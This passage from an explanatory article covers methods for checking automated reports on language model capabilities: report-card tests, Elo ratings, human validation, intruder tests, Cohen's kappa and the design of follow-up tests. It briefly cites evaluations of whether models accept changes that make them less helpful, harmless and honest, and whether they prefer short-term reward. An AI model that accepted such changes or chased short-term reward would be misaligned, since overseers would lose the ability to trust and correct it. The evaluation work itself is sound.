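But PRESS would also leave out the wrong answer of 10. Its prompt tells the writer model to prefer "judgmental phrasing" to ambiguous wording and to avoid mentioning specific problems. When asked how many ways there are to choose three playing cards of different suits, Llama 3 8B answered 1,716 instead of 8,788. Its report card correctly states that it "struggles with combinatorial concepts", but a reader can't tell from this whether the model failed one such question or many.

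### Can a reader tell two models apart?

In the first test, a guesser model receives three questions, along with two models' answers and report cards. It has to match each card to the right set of answers, so random guessing would be right half the time. Yang and colleagues used nine models and 8,640 trials for each subject, with Llama 3.1 405B as the guesser.

They compared the cards with two simpler methods. One gives the guesser sample answers from each model, usually four, instead of a card. The other uses no text and assumes the model with the higher overall score gave the better answers.

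| Correct matches (%) | Report cards | Sample answers | Overall score only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven MMLU subjects, averaged | 68.6 | 62.7 | 66.9 |
| Whether a model accepts changes that would make it less helpful, harmless and honest | 74 | 90 | 56 |
| Whether a model prefers short-term reward | 80 | 95 | 60 |
| Correcting Chinese grammar | 78 | 82 | not available |

On the MMLU subjects, the cards beat the overall score by less than two percentage points, so much of their value to the guesser may have come from showing which model was better overall. The comparison is a little unfair to the cards, because the overall-score method uses the correct answers to mark the quiz, while the guesser has to work out which answers are right. Still, a page of prose should probably beat a single number by more than this.

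The cards were far more useful for the two safety topics, where they beat the overall score by 18 and 20 points. A short description can convey whether a model refuses politely, agrees after some hesitation or explains its principles, which a score can't.

Sample answers did even better on these topics, but largely because models use recognizable phrases such as "As an AI language model". When Yang and colleagues removed the models' explanations, leaving only their final choices, the cards did better than the sample answers. The cards also did best when another model had paraphrased the MMLU answers. This is good evidence that the cards describe what the models do and not just how they write.

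In other experiments on four MMLU subjects, cards with bullet points averaged 69 percent, compared with 62.5 percent for cards written as a single paragraph. The bullet-point cards also did better than sample answers almost twice as long. ACD's overview, which is partly continuous prose, might therefore work better as a list with one entry per cluster.

The choice of guesser made an even bigger difference. Llama 3.1 405B matched about 78 percent of the cards correctly, Llama 3 70B 67 percent, and Llama 3 8B only 45 percent, no better than a coin toss. The test therefore measures how much a particular reader can get out of a summary. A high score with a strong language model doesn't show that a busy auditor would do equally well.

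### Does the summary match actual performance?

The second test uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. Every model starts at 1,200 points, and after each comparison its rating changes:

new rating = old rating + 32 × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. E is the expected result:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) / 400))

If both models have 1,200 points, E is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points. A model with 1,400 points that beats one with 1,200 gains only about 8, because it was expected to win.

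Yang and colleagues calculated two sets of ratings, one by comparing the models' actual answers and the other by having a judge model (GPT-4o mini) read pairs of report cards and decide which described the better student. The card-based ratings matched the first set more closely than Chatbot Arena's general ratings or ratings based on sample answers did. They also required only two comparisons for each pair of models, instead of 120 on MMLU.

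This check is useful, but it tests only the ranking of models. A card can rank a model correctly and still be wrong about its strengths and weaknesses. ACD's sample report would probably pass despite its misplaced emphasis on proofs, because a judge comparing it with a report on Llama 3 8B would very likely prefer GPT-4o, which is correct.

Calculating ratings separately for each cluster could catch that kind of error. Llama 3 8B was also tested on all 1,330 families from GPT-4o's run, so the results for such a comparison exist. Another way is to check the report's claims one by one.

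### Can people use it?

The third test is the weakest. Eighteen volunteers provided 230 sets of ratings, scoring the cards from 1 to 5 for relevance, informativeness and clarity. The averages were above 4 on all three. But for each question, the volunteers read only the part of the card that a language model had picked out as relevant. This almost guarantees a good score for relevance and spares readers the work of finding that part themselves.

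The ratings also show only that people liked the excerpts, not that a card would help anyone make a better decision, such as which model to choose for a physics tutor. A confident but wrong sentence can still be clear and seem informative. Yang and colleagues describe their human evaluation as limited and suggest a larger one.

They also tried replacing the volunteers with a language model, but its scores agreed only weakly to moderately with the volunteers', and ratings of clarity showed almost no correlation. A high clarity score from a model is therefore weak evidence that a report is easy to read.

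### Keeping the evidence attached

The simplest remedy is to require a count and a link for every claim. The count gives the number of families passed and failed, and the link leads to the tasks themselves through their permanent identifiers. Here is how some of GPT-4o's claims might look:

| Claim in the sample report | Claim with its evidence |
|---|---|
| Weaknesses in basic mathematical proofs | Failed 2 of 21 families on proofs (links to both) |
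| Strong spatial reasoning | Correctly described the creases after four folds (link); failed 13 of 51 families on spatial manipulation (links) |
| Useful for legal research | Passed 41 of 41 families on legal texts, with GPT-4o as the judge of open-ended answers (links) |
| Struggles with experimental design | Failed 1 of 69 families on scientific reasoning and experiment design (link) |

Software can then check the claims. For instance, it could flag every weakness attributed to a cluster whose success rate is above the overall rate. This would have flagged the claims about proofs and experimental design. The software would also have rejected the sentence about strategic planning until the scientist model named a cluster. It could also list the clusters with the lowest success rates and flag any that the overview leaves out, which would have included puzzles, spatial manipulation and data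 interpretation.

A flagged claim isn't necessarily wrong. Two failures on very basic proofs may be worth reporting, but as two failures rather than as a general weakness.

Each general claim should also come with a counterexample, if there is one. For a claimed strength, this is the most similar task that the subject model failed, and for a claimed weakness, the most similar task that it passed. A search for the failures nearest to the origami task might well have found some of the failed spatial tasks. The scientist model would then have had to explain the difference or narrow its claim. The search should cover the whole archive, because the best counterexample may be in another cluster.

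The report should also list what its chapters don't cover. The two clusters missing from the sample report's table of contents hold 217 families, about a sixth of the archive. The list should also include unassigned tasks and groups too small to become clusters, with links so that an auditor can read them.

None of this requires a better language model. The scientist model can still write the explanations, while ordinary code fills in the numbers and links, so the model can't get them wrong. The report will be longer and duller, but most of the evidence can sit behind links.

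### Asking readers to predict new results

The best test of a report is whether people who have read it can predict what the subject model will do next. Yang and colleagues tell their writer model to aim for this when it merges summaries, but they don't have people make predictions in their tests.

For ACD's archive, one could set aside 330 families at random before clustering and write the report from the other 1,000. Near-copies of a task should stay on the same side of the split. Three groups of readers would then estimate GPT-4o's chance of success on the held-out tasks, seeing the instructions but not the answers. One group would know only the overall success rate, another would also have the cluster table, and the third would have the table and the report. If the third group's estimates were no more accurate than the second's, the report would not have helped readers predict GPT-4o's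 success any better than the table alone.

The Brier score is a standard way to grade such estimates:

score = (estimated chance − result)²

The result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and lower scores are better. A reader who predicts a 90 percent chance that GPT-4o will pass a task scores 0.01 if it passes and 0.81 if it fails.

We can calculate the baseline that the report would have to beat from the published table. A reader who predicted the overall success rate of about 89 percent for each of the 1,330 families would get an average score of 0.096. Using each cluster's own success rate instead would lower the score by only about 11 percent, to 0.085. Even this slightly overstates the improvement, because the rates come from the same families being predicted. So most of the variation in GPT-4o's results is within the clusters, and a good report could explain some of it, for example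 by describing which kinds of puzzle GPT-4o solves and which it doesn't.

The test would also penalize misleading claims. Suppose a reader concludes from the report that GPT-4o is weak at proofs and gives each proof task a 60 percent chance of success. If the true success rate is 90.5 percent, the reader's average score would be 0.179, about twice as bad as that of someone who had not read the report and knew only the overall rate.

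About 35 of the 330 families would be failures, so the test could detect large differences between reports but not small ones. Adding readers would help only up to a point, since they would all be judging the same few failures. Writing new tasks for the test would help more.

The same test could compare written reports with numerical predictions. *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* describes a system that estimates a model's performance across a space of capabilities and uses the estimates to choose the most informative tests to run next. Such a system might well predict individual results better than a reader with a written report. But a developer would still need the report, or at least the tasks behind it, to understand why the model fails.

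## Checking the map with human judges

A capability map can be wrong in four ways, and each needs its own check:

- **The task isn't valid.** Its instructions are unclear, or it doesn't measure the capability it names.
- **The score is wrong.** The subject model answered correctly and got a 0, or answered badly and got a 1.
- **The tasks in a cluster don't belong together.** A cluster of recipes and riddles could have valid tasks and correct scores, and its success rate would still mean very little.
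- **The label doesn't fit.** The tasks belong together, but the name describes something else.

ACD's human survey covered only the task and the score, so nothing in it supports the 25 clusters or their labels.

### What ACD's survey asked

Lu and colleagues used CloudResearch, an online survey platform, to recruit people with experience of language models. Each participant read a task's description, the capability it was meant to measure and its instructions. They said whether the instructions made sense and fitted the description and capability, and rated the task's difficulty. Then they read GPT-4o's answer and judged whether it completed the task.

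Participants accepted 92.2 percent of the tasks as valid. But the validity question combined several things, so someone who found the instructions clear may not have considered whether repeating a greeting measures string manipulation. Participants also didn't see the scoring code, so a task with clear instructions and a broken scoring rule would have passed.

The paper's appendix on the survey doesn't give the number of tasks or participants, but Lu and colleagues paid 25 cents per task and $329.25 in total, including the platform's fees. They therefore collected at most 1,317 judgments, too few to cover all 1,330 families even once. The margin of error on the 92.2 percent would be about 1.5 percentage points with 1,317 judgments and about 3 with 300.

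Participants earned $15.79 an hour on average, which implies that they spent about 57 seconds on each task. That is enough time to check a sum, but probably not to judge a contract or a proof.

Lu and colleagues compared the automated scores with the participants' verdicts and found an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines two measures: how many of the answers that the automated scoring passed were also accepted by people, and how many of the answers that people accepted it passed. As a formula:

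F1 = 2 × both / (2 × both + scoring only + people only)

Here "both" is the number of answers that people and the automated scoring both accepted, and the other two terms count answers that only one of them accepted.

An F1 of 0.86 is fairly easy to reach when most answers are correct. Suppose people accept 75 of 100 answers and a judge passes all 100. Its F1 would be 150 / 175, or 0.86, although it never caught a failure. Lu and colleagues describe their F1 scores as "class-balanced" at one point. If that means they averaged the F1 for successes with the F1 for failures, this judge would score only 0.43, and 0.86 would be a much better result. Their confusion matrix, which counts every combination of verdicts, is easier to interpret. It shows that the automated scoring more often passed an answer that people rejected than failed one that they accepted.

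The paper also doesn't report how often participants agreed with each other. Without that, we can't tell how often the automated scoring was wrong and how often the task was one people would disagree about.

### Lenient marking on hard tasks

The agreement was reasonably good for tasks that people rated from "very easy" to "difficult", but it dropped for "very difficult" ones. GPT-4o's success rate fell sharply as tasks got harder when the participants judged its answers, but changed little under the automated scoring.

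The obvious explanation is that the judge model accepts answers to hard tasks because they look good. People may also have been too strict. Participants had at most two minutes, and those who didn't know the subject might have rejected a correct answer because they couldn't follow it. Seeing GPT-4o fail probably didn't make participants rate tasks as harder, because the question about difficulty comes before GPT-4o's answer in the survey script. Specialists with more time could settle the matter by re-marking the answers to a sample of the hardest tasks.

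If the judge model is at fault, the map hides weaknesses where a developer would most want to find them. It may also distort comparisons between clusters. In the four clusters with no failures, such as the legal one, a judge model probably has to mark most answers. Advanced mathematics, the weakest cluster, has more tasks with one correct answer, so stricter marking there could explain some of the gap.

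The judge model can also mark correct answers wrong, and both examples that Lu and colleagues print are mathematical. One is the quadratic equation described earlier. In the other, GPT-4o had to find the volume of a cone with its top cut off, 10 units high with radii of 5 and 3, and correctly answered 490π/3.

Once people have checked the scores in a cluster, its success rate is easy to correct. GPT-4o passed 73 of the 104 families in the puzzle cluster, or 70.2 percent. If people found that 6 of those passes were wrong answers and 2 of the 31 failures were correct ones, the number of passes would fall to 69, or 66.3 percent.

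### Spotting the intruder

To find out whether tasks belong together, you can mix in one that doesn't and see if people notice. Chang, Gerrish and colleagues (2009), in *Reading Tea Leaves*, developed this kind of test for topic models, programs that sort a collection of documents into topics, each represented by a list of typical words. Course slides by Mayhew (2013) set out the steps:

1. Pick a topic at random and take its five most probable words.
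2. Add a word that is improbable in this topic but probable in another.
3. Shuffle the six words and ask a person to find the intruder.

The intruder has to be a typical word from another topic. If it were a rare word, people could pick it out for being rare, even if the other five had nothing in common.

For a capability map, the six items would be tasks. People should see only the instructions, without the cluster's label or the subject model's results. The five members should be chosen at random, because tasks from the centre of a cluster would make it look more coherent than it is.

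A person who guesses will find the intruder one time in six. Over 12 rounds, they will average two correct answers and get five or more less than 4 percent of the time. If a cluster is good, judges should get far more than five right.

The test measures different things depending on which cluster the intruder comes from. If people can't pick out a recipe placed among five tasks from ACD's largest cluster, the tasks in that cluster don't belong together. If they can't pick out a proof placed among five advanced mathematics tasks, the proof and advanced mathematics clusters may both be coherent, but the border between them is doubtful, and so is the gap between their success rates. It's worth running some rounds with unrelated intruders and some with closely related ones.

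A group of tasks can score well on this test just because the tasks are superficially similar. If five tasks all mention chess, the intruder is easy to find, even if the five require entirely different skills. If the map groups tasks by skill, the intruder should share the subject of the other tasks. For example, writing a story about a chess player would be a good intruder among chess problems.

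Statistical measures can't replace human judges. Chang and colleagues found that topic models that were better at predicting unseen text sometimes produced topics that made less sense to people. Similarly, a high silhouette score means that the embeddings in a cluster lie close together, but a person may still not see what the tasks have in common.

### Matching tasks to labels

The earlier test for broad and narrow labels checks one label at a time. To check whether people can tell the labels apart, a researcher can show them a task with five labels and ask which fits best. One label is from the task's own cluster, three are from neighbouring clusters and one is from a distant cluster. People should also be able to answer "none of these".

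The judges' wrong answers are useful for finding faults in the map. If judges often put advanced mathematics tasks under "Mathematical and Logical Proof Construction and Verification", the two labels need rewording or the clusters need merging. If they often choose "none of these", the label probably describes only part of its cluster. If they choose the distant label, the task is most likely in the wrong cluster.

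This is a harder test than asking whether a label is accurate. Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 183 of Clio's clusters by hand and judged the titles accurate for 99 percent of clusters from ordinary conversations and 96 percent of those from conversations that Anthropic's safety tools had flagged. On average, about 3 percent of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there. These are good results, but a title like "Writing assistance" would be accurate for many clusters. The titles that failed for flagged conversations usually described the type of harm too generally, which is a serious fault if a safety team uses titles to decide what to read.

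A still harder test is to have people write the label themselves. *ProxAnn* (Hoyle, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues, 2025) did this with topics from Wikipedia articles and summaries of US bills. For one group of bills, the labels included "Labor Laws and Protections" and "Individual Protection Laws", which would lead a reader to expect rather different bills. If three people each write a label for an ACD cluster and none of the labels resembles GPT-4o's, GPT-4o's label needs rechecking.

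### Planting categories in advance

It's hard to prove that a grouping is correct when nobody knows the right answer. One solution is to create data with known categories and see whether the software finds them.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio this way. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude invent narrower topics within each, write requests on those topics in 15 languages, and then write replies. This produced the 19,476 synthetic conversations mentioned earlier. Clio grouped them into small clusters without knowing the categories, then received the list of 20 and assigned each cluster to one of them. The 94 percent accuracy reported earlier is the share of conversations that ended up in the right category.

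Clio had the list for the last step, so the 94 percent doesn't show that it would have produced the same categories without it. When Tamkin and colleagues ran it without the list, most of its categories were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

Clio was less accurate on a second set of 19,488 conversations about harmful topics, reaching 84 percent across 18 categories. Tamkin and colleagues suggest two reasons. Claude tends to be evasive about such topics, which affected both the synthetic data and Clio's handling of it, and some categories overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Anyone mapping dangerous abilities should therefore test the method on dangerous topics, since a good result on everyday ones may not carry over.

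The same approach would work for ACD. One could write 20 tasks on each of five skills that the archive lacks, mix them in with the 1,330 families, and rerun the whole process. Adding a sixth skill with only 10 tasks would show what happens to a group below the minimum cluster size of 16. (Zeng and colleagues planted weaknesses instead of categories to test EvalTree.) Planted tasks are usually cleaner than real ones, so the process should at least recover them, but doing so wouldn't guarantee that the real clusters are right.

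### Can a language model replace the human judges?

Human judges are slow and expensive, so it would be convenient if a language model could do these checks. Hoyle and colleagues tested this with a procedure that anyone could adapt to a capability map:

1. **Label.** A person reads seven documents and 15 keywords from a group and writes a name for what they have in common.
2. **Fit.** They read seven more documents, chosen to range from typical of the group to barely related, and rate from 1 to 5 how well each fits the name they wrote.
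3. **Rank.** They put these documents in order, from most to least representative.

If the group is good, judges should give high ratings to the documents that the software scores as typical. For ACD's clusters, HDBSCAN's membership strengths could serve as the software's scores. Hoyle and colleagues also included an Amazon review of kitchen sponges to catch careless participants.

Judges rated eight topics from each of three methods on each collection, with at least four judges per topic. The table shows how well they agreed on the fit ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement no better than chance.

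| Method that formed the groups | Wikipedia articles | US bills |
|---|---|---|
| Mallet, a version of a topic model from 2003 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| CTM, a neural topic model | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| BERTopic, which clusters text embeddings, as ACD does | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Groups based on known Wikipedia categories | 0.80 | not tested |

The old method did at least as well as the newer ones overall. People agreed much less about the bills, which are more specialized. Maps with clusters on law or advanced mathematics could have the same problem, because members of the public may not be able to judge which tasks belong.

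Language models then followed the same steps. Hoyle and colleagues found that the best models were statistically indistinguishable from a human participant and concluded that they are a reasonable substitute. They also noted that the usual automatic scores for topics match human judgments poorly.

This is encouraging, but the standard is one ordinary participant. On the bills, where people agreed with each other only weakly, a model could match that standard and still often be wrong. Its verdicts also may not hold up for judgments about why a model failed, so it's sensible to have a model check all 25 clusters and have people check some of the same ones to test its verdicts.

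### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure how often language models notice an important detail in a problem and then drop or misuse it, a failure he called "Compositional Collapse". Twelve models solved mathematical word problems in 11 languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 inspected 2,316 of their answers. It found the failure in every model, and under Beesetty's original method this was each model's most common failure.

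He then asked native speakers of each of the 11 languages to judge 179 of the answers. They rated 142 as wrong and said, for each one, whether the model had detected a detail and then dropped it.

| | Claude: detail dropped | Claude: not dropped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person: detail dropped | 38 | 14 | 52 |
| Person: not dropped | 56 | 34 | 90 |
| Total | 94 | 48 | 142 |

Claude and the native speakers agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 of the 142 answers, or 50.7 percent. But two people who answered by tossing coins would also agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

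κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each side says yes. Claude said yes for 94 of 142 answers (66.2 percent) and the native speakers for 52 (36.6 percent). If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 0.662 × 0.366 = 24.2 percent of the time and both would say no 0.338 × 0.634 = 21.4 percent of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 45.7 percent, and:

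κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) = 0.093

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. So Claude and the native speakers agreed about the reason for a failure hardly more often than chance would predict. But they agreed 97.8 percent of the time on whether the answer was correct, with a kappa of 0.932.

Any map that sorts failures by cause could have the same gap, with accurate success rates but nearly arbitrary explanations for the failures.

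### Poor instructions can look like a vague category

Beesetty tested whether the kappa of 0.093 meant that the category was too vague for anyone to apply. A second native speaker of each language judged the 142 wrong answers without knowing the earlier verdicts, and this second group marked 21 of them as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups of people agreed with a kappa of 0.659, while neither group's kappa with Claude was above 0.094. People could apply the category fairly consistently, so the problem was with Claude's verdicts.

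The cause was mostly the instructions. Claude's differed from those for the native speakers in four ways:

- Its definition included details that the model had "noticed or invented", while theirs covered only noticed ones.
- It had to look for evidence of every type of failure in every answer, which may have encouraged it to find some.
- It got no example.
- It had to judge each answer against the reference answer.

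Beesetty then gave the same model the native speakers' instructions. On the 106 answers for which everyone gave a definite verdict, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636, nearly as high as the agreement between people. He can't tell which of the four differences mattered most.

This helps anyone who wants to automate the checks, because a prompt is easy to rewrite. It also shows why two people should judge the same items. With only one judge, Beesetty would have blamed the category. But both groups read the same definition and example, so they may have agreed partly because the example led them to the same narrow reading.

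Large disagreements can also reveal broken tasks. In one word problem, a man's dogs each have 13 puppies with spots, and the model must work out what percentage of all the puppies are spotted. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", which changes the answer from 89 to 11 percent. None of the 12 models got the reference answer in either language. Claude recorded a dropped detail in 27 of 32 such cases, while the two groups of people did so in 4 and 8. The models had solved the translated problem, from which the detail was already missing.

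Before finding this, Beesetty had calculated that Claude reported the failure 1.81 times as often as people did. Excluding the set of problems that contained this one lowered the ratio to 1.17. When there is a large gap between a judge model and people, someone should therefore read the tasks before attributing the gap to the judge.

### How the order of the tests changes the result

Beesetty's software checked the categories in a fixed order and gave each wrong answer the first one that matched, but 50.1 percent of the wrong answers had evidence for more than one category. Nearly all of these showed both a dropped detail and "Reasoning Drift", in which a model starts correctly and then makes an error that spreads through the later steps.

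Checking for drift first made drift the most common failure in 11 of the 12 models. With the same answers and the same evidence from Claude, the share of failures attributed to dropped details ranged from 26.4 to 76.4 percent across the six possible orders that made a difference.

A map that reports one cause per failure should also report the share of failures with evidence for several causes. The share of failures with any evidence for a given cause is a safer figure, because it doesn't depend on the order in which causes are considered. These shares will add up to more than 100 percent, which is awkward in a chart but more accurate.

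ErrorMap is probably exposed to a similar problem, since it labels only the first major error in each answer. Its short labels also changed with the wording of the prompt.

Beesetty's study is small. Its only author also served as the Telugu reviewer in the first round, and it tests one set of categories that he devised himself. The problems are all school mathematics and come from only eight basic templates. Each language had one reviewer per round, so the results can't distinguish a strict reviewer from a difficult language. He hypothesizes that failure patterns reported with other sets of categories can also come from the method of measurement. Other studies shouldn't expect the same kappa of 0.093, but the checks take little effort and are worth doing.

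### Are the categories real causes?

Even if everyone agrees on which failures belong in a category, those failures may not have a single cause. People would agree almost perfectly on which failed tasks mention dogs, but "failures involving dogs" would be a useless diagnosis.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, separate four things that discussions of failure often run together:

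| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| A failure | GPT-4o answers 10 instead of 12 |
| A category chosen by researchers | "Calculation error" |
| The underlying failure mode | Whatever in the model produces such errors, which nobody has observed |
| A fix | Letting the model run Python code |

Arbuzov and colleagues treat published categories as a rough proxy for the underlying failure modes, and acknowledge that nobody has independently measured how good a proxy they are. The number of categories also depends on how finely researchers divide the failures. ErrorAtlas has 17, but another team could reasonably have chosen 10 or 30.

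Categories don't match fixes one to one. A Python interpreter can prevent errors in arithmetic, unit conversion, counting and dates, which a map might show as four separate weaknesses. A single category can also need several fixes. GPT-4o might fail some tasks in a puzzle cluster because it loses track of the rules and others because it can't count letters.

The best evidence that the failures in a category share a cause is what happens to them when a developer changes the system. If giving GPT-4o a calculator eliminates the failures in one category and leaves those in other categories unchanged, that suggests the category has captured something about how the model fails. If only half of the category's failures disappear, the category should probably be split. Even if they all disappear, the evidence isn't conclusive, because a calculator could solve several unrelated problems at once.

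Categories based on a model's written reasoning need particular caution. People can agree that a model wrote down a detail and later ignored it, but their agreement only confirms what the text shows, because the written steps may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

A category that collects similar failures can help a developer choose which tasks to read next, even if the failures may not share a mechanism. It becomes misleading when a report presents it as the explanation for those failures. ACD's clusters are less informative about causes than ErrorAtlas's categories, because they group tasks by their descriptions and contain mostly successes.

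### A checking plan for 25 clusters

People can't check every result, so they should concentrate on those that could change the map. ACD's main run has 1,187 passes and 143 failures. It makes sense to check every failure, because there are few of them and each has a large effect on its cluster. For the passes, a random sample of 10 from each cluster and 30 from the largest one gives 270 to check.

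| Question | What people do | Amount of work | What it buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the task valid, and is the score right? | Two people independently check the instructions, scoring rule and answer | 143 failures and 270 passes, or 826 judgments | A verdict on every failure; the share of wrong passes to within about 3 points |
| Do the tasks belong together? | Find the intruder among six tasks | 12 rounds per cluster, or 300 in total | Identifies clusters where people do little better than guessing |
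| Does the label fit? | Choose between five labels or "none of these" | 10 tasks per cluster, two people each, or 500 judgments | The overall rate of correct matches to within about 5 points; a list of labels that people confuse |

The 95 percent margin of error is 3 points for the share of passes that are wrong, assuming that share is about 8 percent, and 5 points for how often people choose the right label, assuming they do so about 80 percent of the time. The estimate for the passes has to weight each cluster by its size, since the plan samples small clusters more heavily than large ones.

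At ACD's rate of 25 cents each, the 826 judgments would cost about $207 before fees. A realistic budget for careful work would be several times higher, because checking a scoring rule requires someone who can read code, and the legal and mathematical clusters need specialists.

The precision for individual clusters is much worse than for the whole map. GPT-4o passed all 41 families in the legal cluster. Suppose a lawyer checks a random sample of these passes and agrees with every one:

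| Passes checked, all confirmed | Wrong passes that could remain among the 41 (95 percent confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | Up to 9 |
| 20 | Up to 4 |
| 30 | Up to 2 |
| 41 | 0 |

The true success rate could therefore be 78 percent even with ten confirmed passes. That may be good enough for an overview, but anyone relying on the legal cluster should have a lawyer read all 41 answers. The last row assumes that the lawyer makes no mistakes.

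Intruder tests are just as imprecise for a single cluster. If people find 9 of 12 intruders, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points either way, so the result can't show that one good cluster is more coherent than another. It's worth running another 20 or 30 rounds on clusters with fewer than about 8 correct answers before merging or splitting them.

Two people should judge each item so that their agreement can be measured with kappa. In Beesetty's study, 121 pairs of judgments gave a kappa of 0.659, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.514 to 0.785. Under similar conditions, 413 pairs would give an interval roughly half as wide. The judge model should then mark the same items using the same instructions. If it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, it can check the rest of the archive.

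The sample has to include the difficult clusters from the start. Beesetty's early results came from the six languages whose reviewers finished first, which were also the languages in which the models did best. In those results, kappa was 0.280, and Claude and people reported the failure at almost the same rate. A team that starts with recipes and dialogue because they are quick to mark could be similarly misled.

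When two judges disagree, a third should read the task before judging the answer, since the instructions may be at fault. It's best to keep the original verdicts as well as the final one. A cluster's success rate is less certain if its judges often disagreed, and the map can show this.

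## Turning a discovered pattern into a repeatable test

GPT-4o's success rate of 54.8 percent on advanced mathematics is a good reason to test it again on that kind of problem. The retest needs new tasks, because the pattern was found in the same 31 families that produced this figure. It also needs a written plan, so that other people can run the same test on GPT-4o or a later model.

### Why the discovery tasks can't confirm the pattern

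Some failures in an archive are just bad luck. ACD records a failure when the subject model gets a task wrong in at least three of five attempts. A model that solves a task 90 percent of the time will still do this in about 0.9 percent of cases:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

If all 1,330 families were single tasks of this kind, chance alone would produce about 11 failures. A report is especially likely to feature these because failures on easy tasks are surprising. The arithmetic question that GPT-4o answered with 10 instead of 12 could be one of them.

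| Chance of solving the task on each attempt | Chance that ACD records a failure | Expected failures among 1,330 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 90% | 0.9% | 11 |
| 80% | 5.8% | 77 |
| 75% | 10.4% | 138 |

ACD recorded 143 failures. A model with no weak area and a 75 percent chance of passing each task would have produced nearly as many, but they would be spread evenly over the map. It would fail about 3 of the 31 advanced mathematics families, while GPT-4o failed 14. GPT-4o's weakness in advanced mathematics is therefore probably real, though the map may exaggerate it, since the lowest of 25 success rates is likely to be low partly by chance.

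GPT-4o's results had also shaped the families during revision. Someone who reads 14 failures and then describes what they have in common will produce a description that fits those 14, so testing it on the same tasks would prove nothing.

Rerunning the failed tasks is still useful for weeding out flukes. If GPT-4o normally solves a task 90 percent of the time, it would solve it in about 18 of 20 new attempts, and the task could be removed from the list of failures. The tasks it keeps failing are reliable examples of the weakness, but only new tasks can show whether the weakness extends beyond them.

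### Stating a claim that could fail

"GPT-4o struggles with advanced mathematics" is too vague to test, because almost any result would fit it. The cluster's label mentions "multi-step problem-solving", and the failed arithmetic task also had several operations in a row. A more precise claim would be:

> GPT-4o solves fewer than 70 percent of mathematics problems that take five steps, where each step uses the result of the one before.

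The threshold is a choice based on the puzzle cluster, the next weakest on the map, where GPT-4o passed about 70 percent of the tasks. A lower pass rate on the new problems would put long calculations at the top of a developer's list of weaknesses. If GPT-4o solves 85 percent of the new problems, the claim is wrong.

Next, the plan has to define which tasks count. In this case, each problem could have one numerical answer and use only secondary-school operations, with no proofs, diagrams or shortcuts that skip a step. To check the definition, two people can each use it to sort the same 20 candidate problems. If they often disagree, the definition needs more detail.

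The people who write the fresh tasks should work from the definition, preferably without seeing the failed families. Changing the numbers in a failed problem would copy its faults, such as ambiguous wording. If a language model writes the tasks, it should be a model other than GPT-4o. The writers also shouldn't test drafts on GPT-4o and keep the ones it fails, because that would build the pattern into the test.

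The test also needs similar tasks that GPT-4o should pass. For every five-step problem, the writers can add five short questions, one for each step. The results can help a developer distinguish between two faults that need different fixes. Suppose GPT-4o solves 55 percent of the long problems, and its errors on single steps are independent. If it gets 99 percent of the single steps right, we would expect it to solve about 95 percent of the long problems (0.99⁵ = 0.95), so it must have trouble connecting the steps. If it gets only 89 percent of the single steps right, we would expect about 56 percent (0.89⁵ = 0.56), so long problems are hard for it only because they have more steps to get wrong.

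### Fixing the conditions and running a pilot

ACD limited every reply to 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that reasons in writing can reach such a limit before it answers. Llama 3 8B, given a logic puzzle about people in neighbouring houses, repeated the same few deductions until it ran out of tokens. Some of GPT-4o's failures in advanced mathematics may also be replies that were cut off. The new test should set a generous limit and count how often the model reaches it.

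The plan should also specify the scoring code, the exact prompt, the temperature (which controls how much answers vary, 0.7 in ACD) and the tools the model can use. Letting GPT-4o run Python code, for instance, would test a different claim.

The result also depends on the number of attempts and the rule for combining them. A model with an 80 percent chance of solving a task on each attempt will almost certainly solve it at least once in five tries. It has a 94 percent chance of meeting ACD's standard of at least three successes in five, but only a 33 percent chance of succeeding all five times. One success may be concerning if the ability is dangerous, while a company that wants to automate its accounts needs the model to be right every time.

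The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), written for outside evaluators, covers most of these settings. The Network consists of nine countries and the European Union. The guidance warns that a model's answers can vary even at a temperature of zero. It also warns that two companies can offer the same model with different capabilities, so evaluators should record which provider they used.

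The Network also recommends dividing the tasks into three separate sets: 2 to 5 tasks for exploring, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 percent for the final result. A final set of 77 tasks would then require 257 to 385 tasks in total. But the Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and a test of five-step problems needs little adjustment, so a pilot with 10 or 15 extra tasks should be enough. Someone should read every reply in the pilot, correct the scoring code and any unclear wording, and leave the pilot tasks out of the final result.

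### How many tasks the test needs

The number of tasks depends on how small a difference the test has to detect. Suppose GPT-4o's true success rate on five-step problems is 55 percent, and we want to show that it is below 70 percent. The usual standard allows a 5 percent chance of finding a difference when there is none, and requires an 80 percent chance (called the power) of finding one that exists. The formula is:

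n = [ (1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁) ]²

Here p₀ is the threshold and p₁ is the true rate. The bell-curve values for the 5 percent level and 80 percent power are 1.96 and 0.84. With p₀ = 0.70 and p₁ = 0.55, the fraction is (0.898 + 0.419) / 0.15 = 8.78, and its square is about 77.

| True success rate | Tasks needed to show that it is below 70% |
|---|---|
| 60% | 172 |
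| 55% | 77 |
| 50% | 43 |
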